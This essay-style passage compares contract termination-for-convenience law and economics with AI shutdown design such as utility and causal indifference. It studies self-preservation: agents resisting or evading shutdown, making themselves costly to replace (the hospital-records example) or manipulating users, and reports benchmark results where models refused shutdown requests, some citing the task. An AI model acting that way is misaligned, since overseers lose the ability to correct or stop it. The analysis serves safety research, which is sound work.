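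Eisenberg and McDonnell argue that overreliance is rare in practice. One reason is that parties can't vary much of their spending. A promoter who books a rock group has to rent a venue whether or not the group is likely to cancel. Only optional spending that makes the contract more valuable, such as advertising, can lead to overreliance.

They also argue that sellers, including builders, normally cannot overrely, because wasteful spending doesn't increase their damages. The builder with the profitable contract gets expectation damages of 60 (in units of $10,000, as before), which is the price of 100 minus the remaining cost of 40. If it had wasted another 5 along the way, it would still get 60 and be 5 worse off.

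But an investment that lowers the remaining cost increases the damages. Suppose there is a 50% chance of cancellation, and the builder can pay 12 for a machine that has no resale value and would cut the remaining cost from 40 to 20. The machine saves 10 on average, so buying it wastes 2. A fully compensated builder would still buy it, because after a cancellation it would get 80 instead of 60 and end up with 28 instead of 20.

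The federal formula wouldn't prevent this. If the officer used the contract's own profit rate, the builder would get about 72 after a cancellation and keep about 20, compared with 10 without the machine. Eisenberg and McDonnell acknowledge that early spending can lower a seller's total costs and raise its damages, but they think the cases where it would be better to wait are rare enough to ignore.

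Many buyers can't overrely either. Consumers can seldom recover more than the value of what they paid for. A buyer of wheat can get the same wheat elsewhere, and Yvonne loses little if she can resell her food to other restaurants at cost. Some investments are also all-or-nothing. In one example, the buyer of a charter yacht must order a $15,000 radar in advance or lose $100,000 in revenue. Even if there is a 10% chance that the boatbuilder won't deliver, the buyer should order the whole radar, because 90% of a radar would be useless.

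An exception is a buyer who can spend $90,000 on equipment to earn $100,000, with a 15% chance of a breach. The average return is only $85,000, but a buyer who expects full compensation will buy the equipment anyway. Eisenberg and McDonnell don't find the average loss of $5,000 very worrying and point out that the buyer could probably resell much of the equipment.

Finally, nobody can count on full compensation from a court. Eisenberg and McDonnell estimate that the risks of litigation reduce the expected value of a claim to 70–80% of the true loss, before legal fees. The injured party therefore bears part of the risk, like someone whose insurance pays only part of a claim. In the simple investment case, an investor who expected to recover 75% would spend about 77 instead of 100. The joint value would rise from 0 to about 11, out of a possible 25.

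Legal fees may prevent a lawsuit altogether if the claim is small. Eisenberg and McDonnell put the net value of a $200,000 claim that costs $110,000 to pursue at around $50,000. Although the claimant then looks mostly uninsured, their algebra shows that a fixed fee doesn't affect how much a party invests if suing would still be worthwhile, because the party pays the same fee whether it has invested a little or a lot.

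Few of these protections apply to utility indifference. An agent might still be able to reuse what it has invested, but it receives its full correction term without having to go to court.

### Overreliance in the laboratory

People do overinvest when they can collect damages without a lawsuit. *An experimental comparison of reliance levels under alternative breach remedies* (2003) reports that participants invested too much under expectation and reliance damages, but not when damages were a fixed payment.

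A follow-up, *Breach remedies, reliance and renegotiation* (Sloof, Oosterbeek and colleagues, 2001), allowed the parties to renegotiate. It tested the three kinds of damages on 120 participants, who each played 12 rounds, half of them as the buyer. The buyer first chose an investment between 0 and 100, at a cost of that number squared. Each unit of investment added 100 to the value of the deal if the two sides traded. A wheel of fortune then determined whether an outsider would offer the seller 7,000 or nothing for the same goods. The seller could break the contract by paying damages, and the two could then bargain over whether to trade after all.

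The investment was useful only if the seller stayed, so the best amount to invest was 40 when the chance of a high outside offer was 20%, and 20 when that chance was 60%.

| Damages | Predicted investment, 20% chance | Average investment, 20% chance | Predicted investment, 60% chance | Average investment, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of 3,400 | 40 | 46.7 | 20 | 32.2 |
| Expectation damages | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 49.3 |
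| Reliance damages | 50 | 58.1 | 85 or 90 | 68.9 |

With expectation damages, buyers invested almost the same amount whether or not the seller was likely to leave, as the theory of overreliance predicts. With a fixed payment, they invested less when the seller was more likely to leave. They still overinvested at first, but their average in the 60% case fell to 25.8 by their final decision.

The payoffs in the experiment also support Eisenberg and McDonnell's view that overreliance does little harm when a breach is unlikely. In the 20% case, investing 50 instead of 40 reduces the average joint gain from the investment only from 1,600 to 1,500. In the 60% case, investing 50 instead of 20 turns a gain of 400 into a loss of 500. Likewise, an agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown will waste little if shutdown is unlikely.

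Reliance damages led to the highest investment because they gave buyers a second motive. A buyer whose seller left got its investment back but no profit, so it wanted the seller to stay. By investing more, it could make leaving more expensive for the seller. Sloof and colleagues call this the "separation prevention motive", and it is a way of resisting cancellation through investment instead of lobbying.

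### Machines that don't stop

Some preparations mainly help the party that cancels. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines stop safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. Theorem 6 shows that a utility-indifferent agent would not do this if it set back its normal objective even slightly.

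Suppose the safer software takes slightly longer to write, which lowers the agent's score on its normal objective by 0.01. If somebody presses the button and the machines keep running, the agent scores −1,000 on its shutdown objective.

| | Machines that stop | Machines that keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Normal objective if nobody presses the button | 9.99 | 10 |
| Shutdown objective if somebody presses it | 3 | −1,000 |
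| Correction term | 6.99 | 1,010 |
| Total if somebody presses it | 9.99 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that keep running. The designers can't fix this by increasing the penalty, because the correction term would offset all of it.

Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the coin problem, because the refund is central to how utility indifference works. They also see a conflict between two of their requirements. An agent that pursues its normal objective exactly as it would without a shutdown button can't devote any resources to keeping its machines stoppable. But an agent that had to keep them stoppable no matter what might use up enormous resources repeatedly checking them. Armstrong's original version of utility indifference avoids this failure, though not the bad bets mentioned earlier.

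### Investments that benefit the other party

A "cooperative investment" is spending by one party that directly benefits the other, such as a supplier adapting a component to a manufacturer's needs. Che and Chung (1999), in *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, found that expectation damages lead to no cooperative investment. The investor receives its full profit whether or not the deal goes ahead, so any money it spends for the other side's benefit comes out of that profit.

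The same applies to a builder that could make its work easier to hand over. Suppose it can spend 1 on clear records that would save the buyer 6 after a cancellation. With a 50% chance of cancellation, the records save 3 on average, so they are worth keeping. But a fully compensated builder earns 20 without them and 19 with them, whether or not the buyer cancels, so it doesn't keep them.

Che and Chung found that reliance damages work best, and produce the ideal investment if the parties can renegotiate. *Cooperative Investments Induced by Contract Law* (Schweizer, 2004) gives a version of the argument. An investor that would only get a refund if the other party backed out wants the deal to go ahead. If it invests more, the other party has more to gain from going ahead and would owe a larger refund for backing out. At the right contract price, these effects lead the investor to invest the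 ideal amount.

This solution doesn't carry over to shutdown. It depends on the investor wanting to avoid cancellation, and utility indifference is supposed to remove that motive. Schweizer's argument also assumes that the investment makes no difference to the other party if the deal falls through, but the builder's records are useful only in that case. The records make cancellation cheaper for the buyer and therefore more likely, so a builder that would only get a refund would have a reason not to keep them.

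Schweizer argues that Che and Chung reached their negative result about expectation damages because they let only the investor claim damages. If the contract says how much to invest, the other party should be able to claim damages when the investor spends less than that. Schweizer proves that this produces the best outcome, whether or not the parties can renegotiate, if the contract also sets a suitable level of delivery. In the example, the contract would require the builder to keep the records. A builder that didn't would owe the buyer 6 after a cancellation, or 3 on average, so it would rather spend 1 on keeping them.

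For this to work, a court must be able to tell how much the investor spent. Schweizer accepts that courts may find it easier to verify a delivery than an investment, but points out that reliance damages require the same information.

Designers could try something similar with an AI agent by basing the deduction in the correction term on a fixed standard. In the machinery example, they would always deduct 3, the shutdown score for machines that stop. An agent whose machines kept running would then score −993 after a press, instead of 10. It would choose the safer software if the chance of a press was more than about one in 100,000.

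But an agent that had already built the wrong machines, perhaps by mistake, would lose 1,003 if somebody pressed the button, so it would have a very strong reason to prevent that. A builder that had neglected its records would owe the buyer 6 on cancellation, so it would also have a reason to fight it. A duty like this encourages preparation, but the party remains indifferent to cancellation only if it has done its duty.

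### Duties that come with the payment

Termination clauses don't rely on payment alone to make contractors cooperate. The contractor must stop work, protect property, and promptly tell the contracting officer about any legal proceedings that arise from its subcontracts. The FAR also requires the officer to direct the cleanup of a cancelled construction site, including removing hazards, so that it is safe and healthy. The officer should promptly meet the contractor to discuss matters such as the point at which work stops and the state of any unfinished drawings.

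These rules partly determine how much a party should spend on stopping safely. The officer can decide what the site needs, and the settlement covers reasonable expenses such as storage. The contractor therefore doesn't have to weigh its own profit against the buyer's safety. An AI agent would need to make more of these decisions itself if its operators didn't understand the work well enough to direct the shutdown.

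Most of these duties begin only when the notice arrives, which is too late for many preparations. But the contractor writes its subcontracts long before it knows whether the buyer will cancel. Under the FAR, the contractor must settle cancelled subcontracts under the same rules as its own contract, unless those rules are inappropriate.

A contractor can cancel a subcontract more cheaply if the subcontract gives it the right to do so. Suppose a steel supplier is halfway through an order with a price of 10 and an expected cost of 8. With a termination clause like the government's, the supplier would get about 5. Without one, cancelling could be a breach of contract, and the supplier could claim 6. The FAR's rules on subcontractors' court judgments also favour contractors that have made reasonable efforts to include a termination clause. Contractors therefore have a financial reason to make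 sure they can stop their subcontractors, whereas the agent in Theorem 6 has no such reason to make its machines stoppable.

### What else a stoppable agent needs

Carey and Everitt define three conditions that together guarantee that an agent won't leave its user worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

- **Obedience:** the agent, including any sub-agents, shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
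- **Vigilance:** the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them, given what they know. The agent must not prevent this, for instance by deceiving them.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave the human below the baseline.

The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It would be disobedient if it opened a new chat window when asked to stop, and it would undermine vigilance if it manipulated the user into wanting to carry on.

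The third condition is needed because an agent could obey every order and tell no lies, yet make itself so indispensable that nobody could shut it down without serious loss. Buyers in the experiment did something similar when they invested more to make it expensive for the seller to leave. A builder could do the same by keeping the only usable copy of the drawings.

A contractor's duty to stop work roughly corresponds to obedience, and its duty to protect property to caution. Vigilance has a weaker equivalent, because the contractor must report obstacles to stopping, but the termination rules don't require it to tell the buyer when cancellation would be a good idea.

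Carey and Everitt also consider agents that obey only when they judge that the user really needs them to shut down. Such an agent can avoid harm if it understands the user's values correctly. But it might manipulate the user and ignore their instructions, so a user who simply wanted it to obey would have no control.

Utility indifference satisfies the three conditions only under the strong assumptions described earlier. Carey and Everitt prefer a variant called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent considers the cases where it does and doesn't receive a shutdown instruction, and chooses the plan with the best combined score. It ignores any effect its actions might have on which case occurs.

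This agent has a reason to prepare for both cases. In the machinery example, the combined score is 9.99 + 3 = 12.99 for machines that stop and 10 − 1,000 = −990 for machines that keep running, so the agent chooses the safer software. But like the utility-indifferent agent, it has no incentive to keep its operators properly informed.

Carey and Everitt also propose a more direct method, in which the agent pursues its task but may consider only plans that meet all three conditions. This works by definition if such a plan exists. But vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the human, which the designers would have to specify. If they could do that perfectly, they could build an agent that pursued it, and shutdown instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as favouring plans with small or reversible effects and using other AI systems to debate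 a plan's merits, but they expect some existing methods to fall short.

### Why indifference conflicts with sensible bets

Preparing for an outcome is like betting on it. Yvonne's food order makes money if Xavier finishes on time and loses money if he doesn't. The forum post *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proves that no agent with consistent preferences can always bet sensibly on an event and also be indifferent to whether it happens.

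In the proof, an agent bets sensibly if, between two actions that make the event equally likely, it prefers the one with the higher expected utility. It is indifferent if it prefers whichever action scores higher both when the event happens and when it doesn't, regardless of how the actions affect the event's probability.

In the post's example, Northland and Southland are at war, and an agent can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that the country he visits has a 90% chance of losing. He charges an extra 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

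| Courier visits | Bet on | Utility if Northland wins | Utility if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The two conditions lead the agent in a circle:

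1. If the courier is going to Northland, a sensible agent bets on Southland, which will probably win.
2. An indifferent agent would rather send that bet to Southland, because this saves 0.1 whoever wins.
3. If the courier is going to Southland, a sensible agent bets on Northland.
4. An indifferent agent would rather send that bet to Northland, which is where it started.

The agent in the 2015 paper is indifferent to shutdown, so it will accept bad bets about whether it will be shut down. In the post's example, the agent's goal is to make paperclips, and it can secretly bet on whether anyone will press its shutdown button. It would accept a bet that created one paperclip if nobody pressed the button and destroyed a million if somebody did, even if a press was almost certain.

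The investor with a fixed payment of 100 has the opposite problem. It invests sensibly, putting in 25 when completion and cancellation are equally likely, and expects to gain 75. If it could raise the chance of either outcome to 90%, it would expect to gain 91, investing 81 if completion were the likely outcome and only 1 if cancellation were. It would therefore pay up to 16 for a campaign in either direction, if it could run the campaign before investing. A party that prepares sensibly benefits from knowing which outcome to prepare for, so it has a reason to influence the outcome and make it more predictable.

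The post concludes that a successful design must break at least one of the two conditions, preferably in a limited and predictable way. A commenter doubts that sensible betting is always desirable. For example, an AI that wants to improve human intelligence might consider careful trials, or a virus that raises intelligence and makes people love the AI. If the chance of shutdown is close to zero either way, the betting condition favours the virus because it works faster.

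The commenter suggests giving the shutdown and no-shutdown cases fixed weights, based on how worried the designers are at the start. This is close to causal indifference and amounts to making the agent bet at fixed odds. With equal weights, and a shutdown objective that counts the money spent, an agent facing the earlier investment would always choose 25, which is the right amount if shutdown has a 50% chance. If the chance is 99%, the agent loses 24 on average, compared with 98 for the utility-indifferent agent.

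## Who bears the cost of compensation?

The buyer pays for a termination settlement, but an AI agent's operators pay nothing directly for a correction term, because it only changes a number in the agent's objective. In the earlier machinery example, a correction of 1,010 cost the operators no more than one of 6.99, although they would still have had to deal with machines that kept running.

A settlement affects both whether the buyer cancels and whether the contractor resists. A correction term affects only what the agent does, so its designers can choose whatever amount makes the agent indifferent without worrying that a large one will discourage the operators from shutting the agent down.

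### When cancelling is worthwhile

*Compensation and Incentives to Breach* (Hoeppner, 2024) summarises the theory of "efficient breach" as the view that a party should be free to break a contract and pay expectation damages if its resources would be more productive elsewhere. Since the payment covers the other side's loss, the party will break the contract only if it gains more than the other side loses. The same reasoning applies to a buyer's right to cancel, even though cancelling under that right is not a breach.

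Suppose the builder with the profitable contract has spent 40 (in units of $10,000, as before) and needs another 40 to finish. The buyer has paid nothing yet and has no use for half a building. The work is worth continuing only if the finished building is worth more than 40 to the buyer. If the buyer owes 100 for the finished building and 60 for cancelling, it saves 40 by cancelling, so it will cancel exactly when the finished building is worth less than 40 to it.

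| Contract and payment on cancellation | Cost of finishing | Buyer cancels if the building is worth less than | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable, expectation damages of 60 | 40 | 40 | None |
| Profitable, federal settlement of 50 | 40 | 50 | Cancels buildings worth 40 to 50 |
| Profitable, agreed payment of 75 | 40 | 25 | Finishes buildings worth 25 to 40 |
| Losing, expectation damages of 25 | 75 | 75 | None |
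| Losing, federal settlement of 40 | 75 | 60 | Finishes buildings worth 60 to 75 |

The federal formula makes it too cheap to cancel a profitable contract and too expensive to cancel a losing one. For example, if the profitable building is worth 45, the buyer saves 5 by cancelling, but the builder loses 10.

The two sides could avoid this waste by renegotiating. A price cut of 7 would leave both better off than a cancellation. But during the negotiation, the builder would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its costs, and the buyer to pretend that it was about to cancel.

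An operator pays the agent nothing for shutting it down. A buyer who owed 100 on completion and could cancel for free would abandon any building worth less than 100, even if finishing it would cost only another 40. Operators don't have the same incentive, because they usually pay for an agent's computing time as they go. They can compare the value of the remaining work with its remaining cost, which is the comparison that expectation damages are meant to produce.

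This assumes that nobody else loses from the shutdown. If customers depend on the agent, the correction term gives the operators no reason to consider their losses. The same would be true of the agent if it had interests of its own, since a higher score on its objective might not make up for what it lost.

A termination price also gives the buyer information. Goldberg (2014), in *Protecting Reliance*, describes how a contract can let one party end the work at a price that reflects how much the other party has relied on the deal. A buyer facing a bill for 50 learns roughly how much work it would waste by cancelling. Operators get no bill, so they have to find out some other way what a shutdown would waste, and a utility-indifferent agent has no particular reason to tell them.

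### Cancellation rights as options

Scott and Triantis, in *Embedded Options and the Case Against Compensation in Contract Law*, see no reason for the price of cancelling a contract to equal the seller's loss. They treat the right to cancel as an option that the seller sells to the buyer, much like insurance. Its price depends on what the option is worth to the buyer, what it costs the seller to provide, and the market in which they trade. Scott and Triantis also regard court limits on agreed damages as a form of price control.

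The price of termination can be zero. Goldberg's example is venture capital, in which an investor funds a young company in stages and can stop after any of them. Stopping may leave the company with a half-finished project and no other source of money, yet the investor almost never owes anything, because it already paid for the option to stop through the price of its shares. The investor's self-interest partly protects the company, since the investor will want to continue if the results are good.

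A builder could make a similar bargain. If the job has a 50% chance of being cancelled halfway through, the profitable builder ends up with an average of 15 under the federal settlement and 20 under full compensation. A non-refundable fee of 5 at signing would make up the difference, so the builder should be equally willing to take the job under either arrangement.

But the fee would not make the builder indifferent to cancellation, because the builder keeps it whatever happens. The builder would still be 10 worse off if the buyer cancelled, and so would have a reason to lobby against cancellation. The buyer would also still cancel buildings worth between 40 and 50. An option can be fairly priced when the parties sign and still give both of them the wrong incentives later. Utility indifference requires the right incentives at the time of the shutdown, so paying the agent in advance would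 not help.

Katz takes a middle position in *The Option Element in Contracting*. The parties have to balance an option's fee, duration and exercise price, because these affect how much they invest, what they disclose and what precautions they take. The best balance depends on whether investment, disclosure or precaution matters most to them.

Making cancellation expensive can encourage a party to be careful. *Market Damages, Efficient Contracting, and the Economic Waste Fallacy* argues this about service sellers who fail to finish a job. These sellers can often take steps beforehand to keep the cost of the work manageable, but they are less likely to do so if they will owe the customer less than the full cost of performance. Likewise, a buyer that can cancel cheaply has less reason to check that it needs a building before ordering one.

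In *A Critique of the Efficient Performance Hypothesis*, Kraus (2007) criticises a proposal by the legal scholar Richard Brooks, also based on financial options, and expects it to be less efficient than expectation damages. But Kraus accepts that some contracts contain a promise either to do something or to pay. Someone who pays under such a contract has kept the promise, so the payment isn't damages. A termination clause works similarly, because a buyer that cancels and pays the settlement has done what it agreed to do.

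Scott and Triantis explain persuasively why real prices vary so much, and parties who know their own business may have good reasons to depart from full compensation. But for the buyer to cancel at the right moment without renegotiating, the price of cancelling must equal the contractor's loss.

### Does a price make people readier to walk away?

Efficient breach also assumes that people will break a deal as soon as it pays to do so. But in an experiment Wilkinson-Ryan describes in *Demand for Breach*, 27.9% of participants refused to break a deal even for the highest payout on offer.

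Stating the damages in the contract seems to reduce this reluctance. Wilkinson-Ryan (2010), in *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach*, asked people in online questionnaires how much extra money they would need to break a hypothetical contract. Some read that the contract set the damages, while others read that "the law of contracts" did. The scenarios were otherwise identical, but people would break the contract for less money when it stated the damages.

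*Legal Promise and Psychological Contract* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2012) reports that participants explained that the other party would not be "blindsided". Businesspeople may feel the same way about cancellation. When the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed Wisconsin businessmen and lawyers in 1963, one lawyer recalled that clients objected when their cancelled orders were called breaches of contract, because they did not consider it wrong to cancel an order.

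Hoeppner tested the effect of compensation with real money. The experiment paired 510 online participants, who could exchange messages before playing. The sender in each pair could pass 4 tokens to the receiver, who got 12. The receiver could then return 6 tokens, or return only 2 and pay 10 to do a counting task that might earn more. Each receiver stated the lowest payment for which they would choose the task.

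| What happens if the receiver takes the task | Net gain at which half of receivers would take it |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 23 tokens |
| The receiver pays the sender 4 tokens in compensation | 11 tokens |
| The receiver pays a fine of 4 tokens, and the sender gets nothing | About 20 tokens |
| The experimenter pays the sender 4 tokens | 22 tokens |

These gains are net of any compensation or fine, so having to compensate the sender halved the profit that a typical receiver needed. The design may explain part of this, because possible net gains ran from 0 to 30 tokens with compensation and from 4 to 34 without it, but that 4-token difference is much smaller than the effect.

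When the experimenter paid the sender, the arrangement resembled a correction term, because the injured party lost nothing and the person who walked away paid nothing. This had no clear effect on receivers overall, but it made those who thought they had an agreement with the sender more reluctant to walk away. People seem to feel freer to break a deal when they pay for the damage themselves than when somebody else does.

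These results are a weak basis for predicting how operators will treat an AI agent, since operators may not think they have promised it anything. They are also only a rough guide to termination for convenience, because Hoeppner compared compensation with no compensation, not a written price with a legal rule, and the 2010 questionnaires involved no real contracts. Company directors and officials probably have fewer qualms than the average participant, although Wilkinson-Ryan points out they may still worry about their reputation.

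Compensation also made senders more trusting. All of them passed on their tokens when they knew the receiver would have to compensate them, compared with 82% when there was no remedy. This supports the older argument that suppliers would stop dealing with a government that could cancel without paying.

### What Homeland Security saved by cancelling

In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reviewed more than 17,000 contracts under presidential orders to cut spending and end diversity programs. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations*, published in September 2026, found that DHS fully or partly terminated 438 contracts for convenience between January 20 and September 30, 2025. DHS had already committed about $1.67 billion to them.

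By March 31, 2026, DHS had released $249.2 million from 261 of these contracts, meaning it no longer expected to spend the money on them. It had committed $156.8 million more to 32 others, and the amounts committed to the remaining 145 had not changed. The net amount released was $92.4 million, or about 5.5% of the original commitments.

The $156.8 million includes both settlements and work that continued under partly terminated contracts. More than $48 million of it went to one contract for support at DHS headquarters. DHS had removed only some project management from that contract. GAO does not say how much of the rest went to settlements.

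The figure may not include every settlement either. A contractor generally has a year to submit its settlement proposal, so one that lost its contract in September 2025 could still file after these figures were compiled. DHS could also have paid some settlements from money it committed before the cancellation, which would not count as new spending.

The savings depended heavily on how much of the money remained. The border agency had committed over $194 million to a contract for staff to process migrants in Del Rio, Texas, but released only about $211,000 when it ended the contract. The disaster agency released $8.4 million when it cut back a $26.6 million contract for housing work after Tropical Storm Helene.

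DHS reported that the cancellations could avoid up to $10.5 billion in costs. GAO considers this an overstatement because it is the most DHS could have spent rather than what it would have spent. About 95% of that amount came from 30 ten-year information technology contracts, and DHS still needed much of what they would have supplied. In fiscal year 2025 alone, DHS committed more than $1.7 billion to meet those needs through other government contracts.

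Efficient breach assumes that the buyer knows what it will save. If it expects to save 60 by cancelling but saves only 30, a payment of 50 won't prevent the mistake. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) found similar errors in the savings claimed by the Department of Government Efficiency, the office behind many of the cancellations. In one case, the department counted savings from a military health contract that nobody had cancelled or reduced.

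Government officials who cancel a contract don't pay the settlement themselves. They may cancel for political reasons whatever it costs, or avoid a sensible cancellation because the payment would look like waste. A settlement therefore influences a government less predictably than it would a business owner.

### Projects that cost too much to cancel

A high cancellation payment can keep a project going after the buyer no longer wants it. In October 2010, the British government was trying to cut defence spending and had two aircraft carriers on order. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons that cancelling the second would cost more than building it, and said he had written confirmation of this from BAE Systems, one of the companies building the ships. The government went ahead with the second carrier, HMS Prince of Wales, which entered service in 2019.

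If the figures were right, finishing the ship was cheaper than cancelling it, at least before counting the navy's costs to crew and maintain it. But a company that stood to lose the work had confirmed the cost of cancelling, which gives a buyer a reason to check that figure, though it may be correct.

The cost to the buyer also differs from the cost to the country. Most of a cancellation payment moves money from taxpayers to a contractor, whereas finishing a ship uses up steel and labour. Suppose finishing a project would take resources worth 40 and produce something worth 30. If the price is 100 and cancelling would cost the buyer 75, the buyer loses 70 by finishing and 75 by cancelling. It therefore finishes, which leaves the two sides together 10 worse off than if it had cancelled.

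Utility indifference doesn't create this barrier, because the correction costs operators no money. They can still lose a lot of money if shutting down the agent disrupts work they depend on.

### Becoming expensive to stop

A contractor can make cancellation less attractive by spending money early. Suppose the builder buys most of its materials at the start, so that halfway through the job it has spent 60, rather than 40, of its expected 80. If it can't resell the materials, the federal settlement rises from 50 to 75.

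Now suppose the building turns out to be worth only 35 to the buyer.

| | Materials bought as needed | Materials bought early |
|---|---|---|
| Spent halfway through | 40 | 60 |
| Settlement | 50 | 75 |
| Buyer's loss if it cancels | 50 | 75 |
| Buyer's loss if the work continues | 65 | 65 |
| Buyer's choice | Cancel | Continue |
| Builder's profit | 10 | 20 |

The early purchases earn the builder an extra 10 but cost the buyer 15. The overall loss is 5 because the buyer gets a building worth 35 that would have cost 40 to finish if the builder had waited.

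The settlement rules limit this tactic. The government deducts the value of materials that the contractor keeps or sells, and the contracting officer can question spending that the schedule didn't require. But the contractor may have had an innocent reason to buy early, such as the risk of a price rise, so the officer may find it hard to tell what the motive was.

Full compensation would remove the builder's motive to make cancellation more expensive, because with expectation damages the builder would earn 20 whether or not the buyer cancelled.

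An AI agent whose correction is too small would have the same motive as the builder. It could make itself hard to replace, for example by storing essential records in a form that only it could read. An agent with an exact correction has no reason to do this to prevent shutdown, but it has no reason to avoid it either, and might do it if that helped slightly with its work.

Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's supplies can keep standard records or use its own format, which is a little faster. The agent scores 9.9 on its normal objective with standard records and 10 with its own format. If the hospital shut the agent down, it would lose 2 while taking over from standard records, but 50 if it had to reconstruct everything from the agent's format. Now suppose the agent began making mistakes, and the hospital would lose 30 by leaving it running. The hospital would shut the agent down if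 it had kept standard records, but would put up with the mistakes if it had used its own format.

A utility-indifferent agent uses its own format. The designers could deduct the hospital's losses from the agent's score on the shutdown objective, but the correction term would cancel the deduction, just as it offset the penalty for machines that kept running. A causally indifferent agent would count the deduction. If shutdown otherwise scored 3, its combined score would be 9.9 + 3 − 2 = 10.9 for standard records and 10 + 3 − 50 = −37 for its own format, so it would keep standard records.

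Operators could also approve the work in stages, as venture capitalists do with funding. Releasing money for one stage at a time limits how much a company can commit before the next decision. An operator could give an agent only the computing time and money it needs for each stage and, before approving the next, check that people could still take over. Without that check, the limits would restrict the agent's spending but not its users' dependence on it.

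## How far does the comparison fit today's AI agents?

The comparison fits today's AI agents only loosely, because they have no written objective to add a correction term to. Utility indifference assumes that designers know the normal and shutdown objectives and can work out what the agent expects to score on each, and that the agent always takes the action with the highest total. Most current agents are language models with access to tools, and their developers can't rely on any of these assumptions.

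*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a common way of training language models. Developers have a model write pairs of answers and ask people which they prefer. They use those choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will like, and then use its scores to adjust the original model. Operators give the finished agent instructions in ordinary language. The agent receives no reward while it works, and it may not have learned to pursue whatever the reward model measures.

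Developers could still compensate a model during training by crediting it, whenever they interrupted a task, with the reward it had been on course to earn. Training would then not teach the model to avoid interruptions, much as Armstrong's correction stops a Sarsa robot from learning to avoid the doorway. But this reward could only shape what the model learned from the situations in its training. If the model had come to value finishing tasks for its own sake, nothing would compensate it for an unfinished task when an operator shut it down after training.

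An operator could instead promise the agent something in its instructions, but a promise may have little effect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether language models perform differently when high-utility rather than low-utility consequences are at stake. On one set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% at the first attempt with high-utility consequences, 59.5% with low-utility ones and 57.3% with no incentive. These results are about effort, and a model might respond differently to an offer about its own shutdown.

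### What agents do when someone asks them to stop

The broadest recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026). It took recorded conversations in which an agent was working on a software task, cut each one off at some point, inserted a request to shut down, and recorded how a model responded. It used 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are standard tests of programming and command-line work, and from SWE-chat, which contains real developers' sessions. Each task was tested with seven models, six wordings of the request and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

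Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. The last column of the table comes from a smaller set of trials in which the models could not check who had sent the request.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
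| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

An AI agent can be right to ignore an unsigned shutdown request, because the request may be fake. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models had to read, Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable in one. A contractor seldom faces this problem, because a termination notice comes from a contracting officer it already knows.

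Doubt about the sender doesn't explain every failure to comply. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. About a quarter of all non-compliant responses on SWE-chat gave the reason that the task came first. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, and on SWE-bench about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

Agents were not consistently more or less likely to comply when the request came later in the conversation. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start to 1.2% near the end, and in more of the later refusals the agent claimed that the work was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, while on SWE-chat it stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. How late the request came may not match how much of the work was done.

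A contractor who would get nothing on cancellation has more to lose as the job goes on. For the builder with the profitable contract, the loss would grow from $200,000 at the start to almost $1 million just before completion. Only the SWE-bench results resemble this pattern. In all three collections, the models were most compliant when the request explained that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their changes. That would make sense for an agent that cares about the result, since finishing unwanted work achieves nothing. But on SWE-chat they were almost as compliant when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt without giving a reason.

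The models may also have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Two other language models, acting as judges, rated the SWE-bench conversations about 95% likely to be evaluations and the Terminal-Bench conversations about 98% likely. They rated the SWE-chat conversations 79% likely, about the same as a reference set of genuine conversations.

### Obedience or indifference?

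These trials can't distinguish an indifferent agent from an obedient one, because both stop when asked. The difference would show before the request, in whether the agent would give something up to make the request more or less likely. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant.

Other evidence suggests that current models respond mainly to instructions. Thorstad reports that in Schlatter's experiment with the mathematics problems, one model, Grok 4, still resisted shutdown in 72% of runs when told to comply, but in only 2% when told that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the request explained how to shut down. The models also stopped when told that a more capable system would replace them, which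 gave them a reason for the shutdown but no compensation.

An agent could have a strong incentive to avoid shutdown and still comply because its instructions happen to outweigh that incentive, so a good record of compliance is weak evidence that the agent is indifferent to shutdown.

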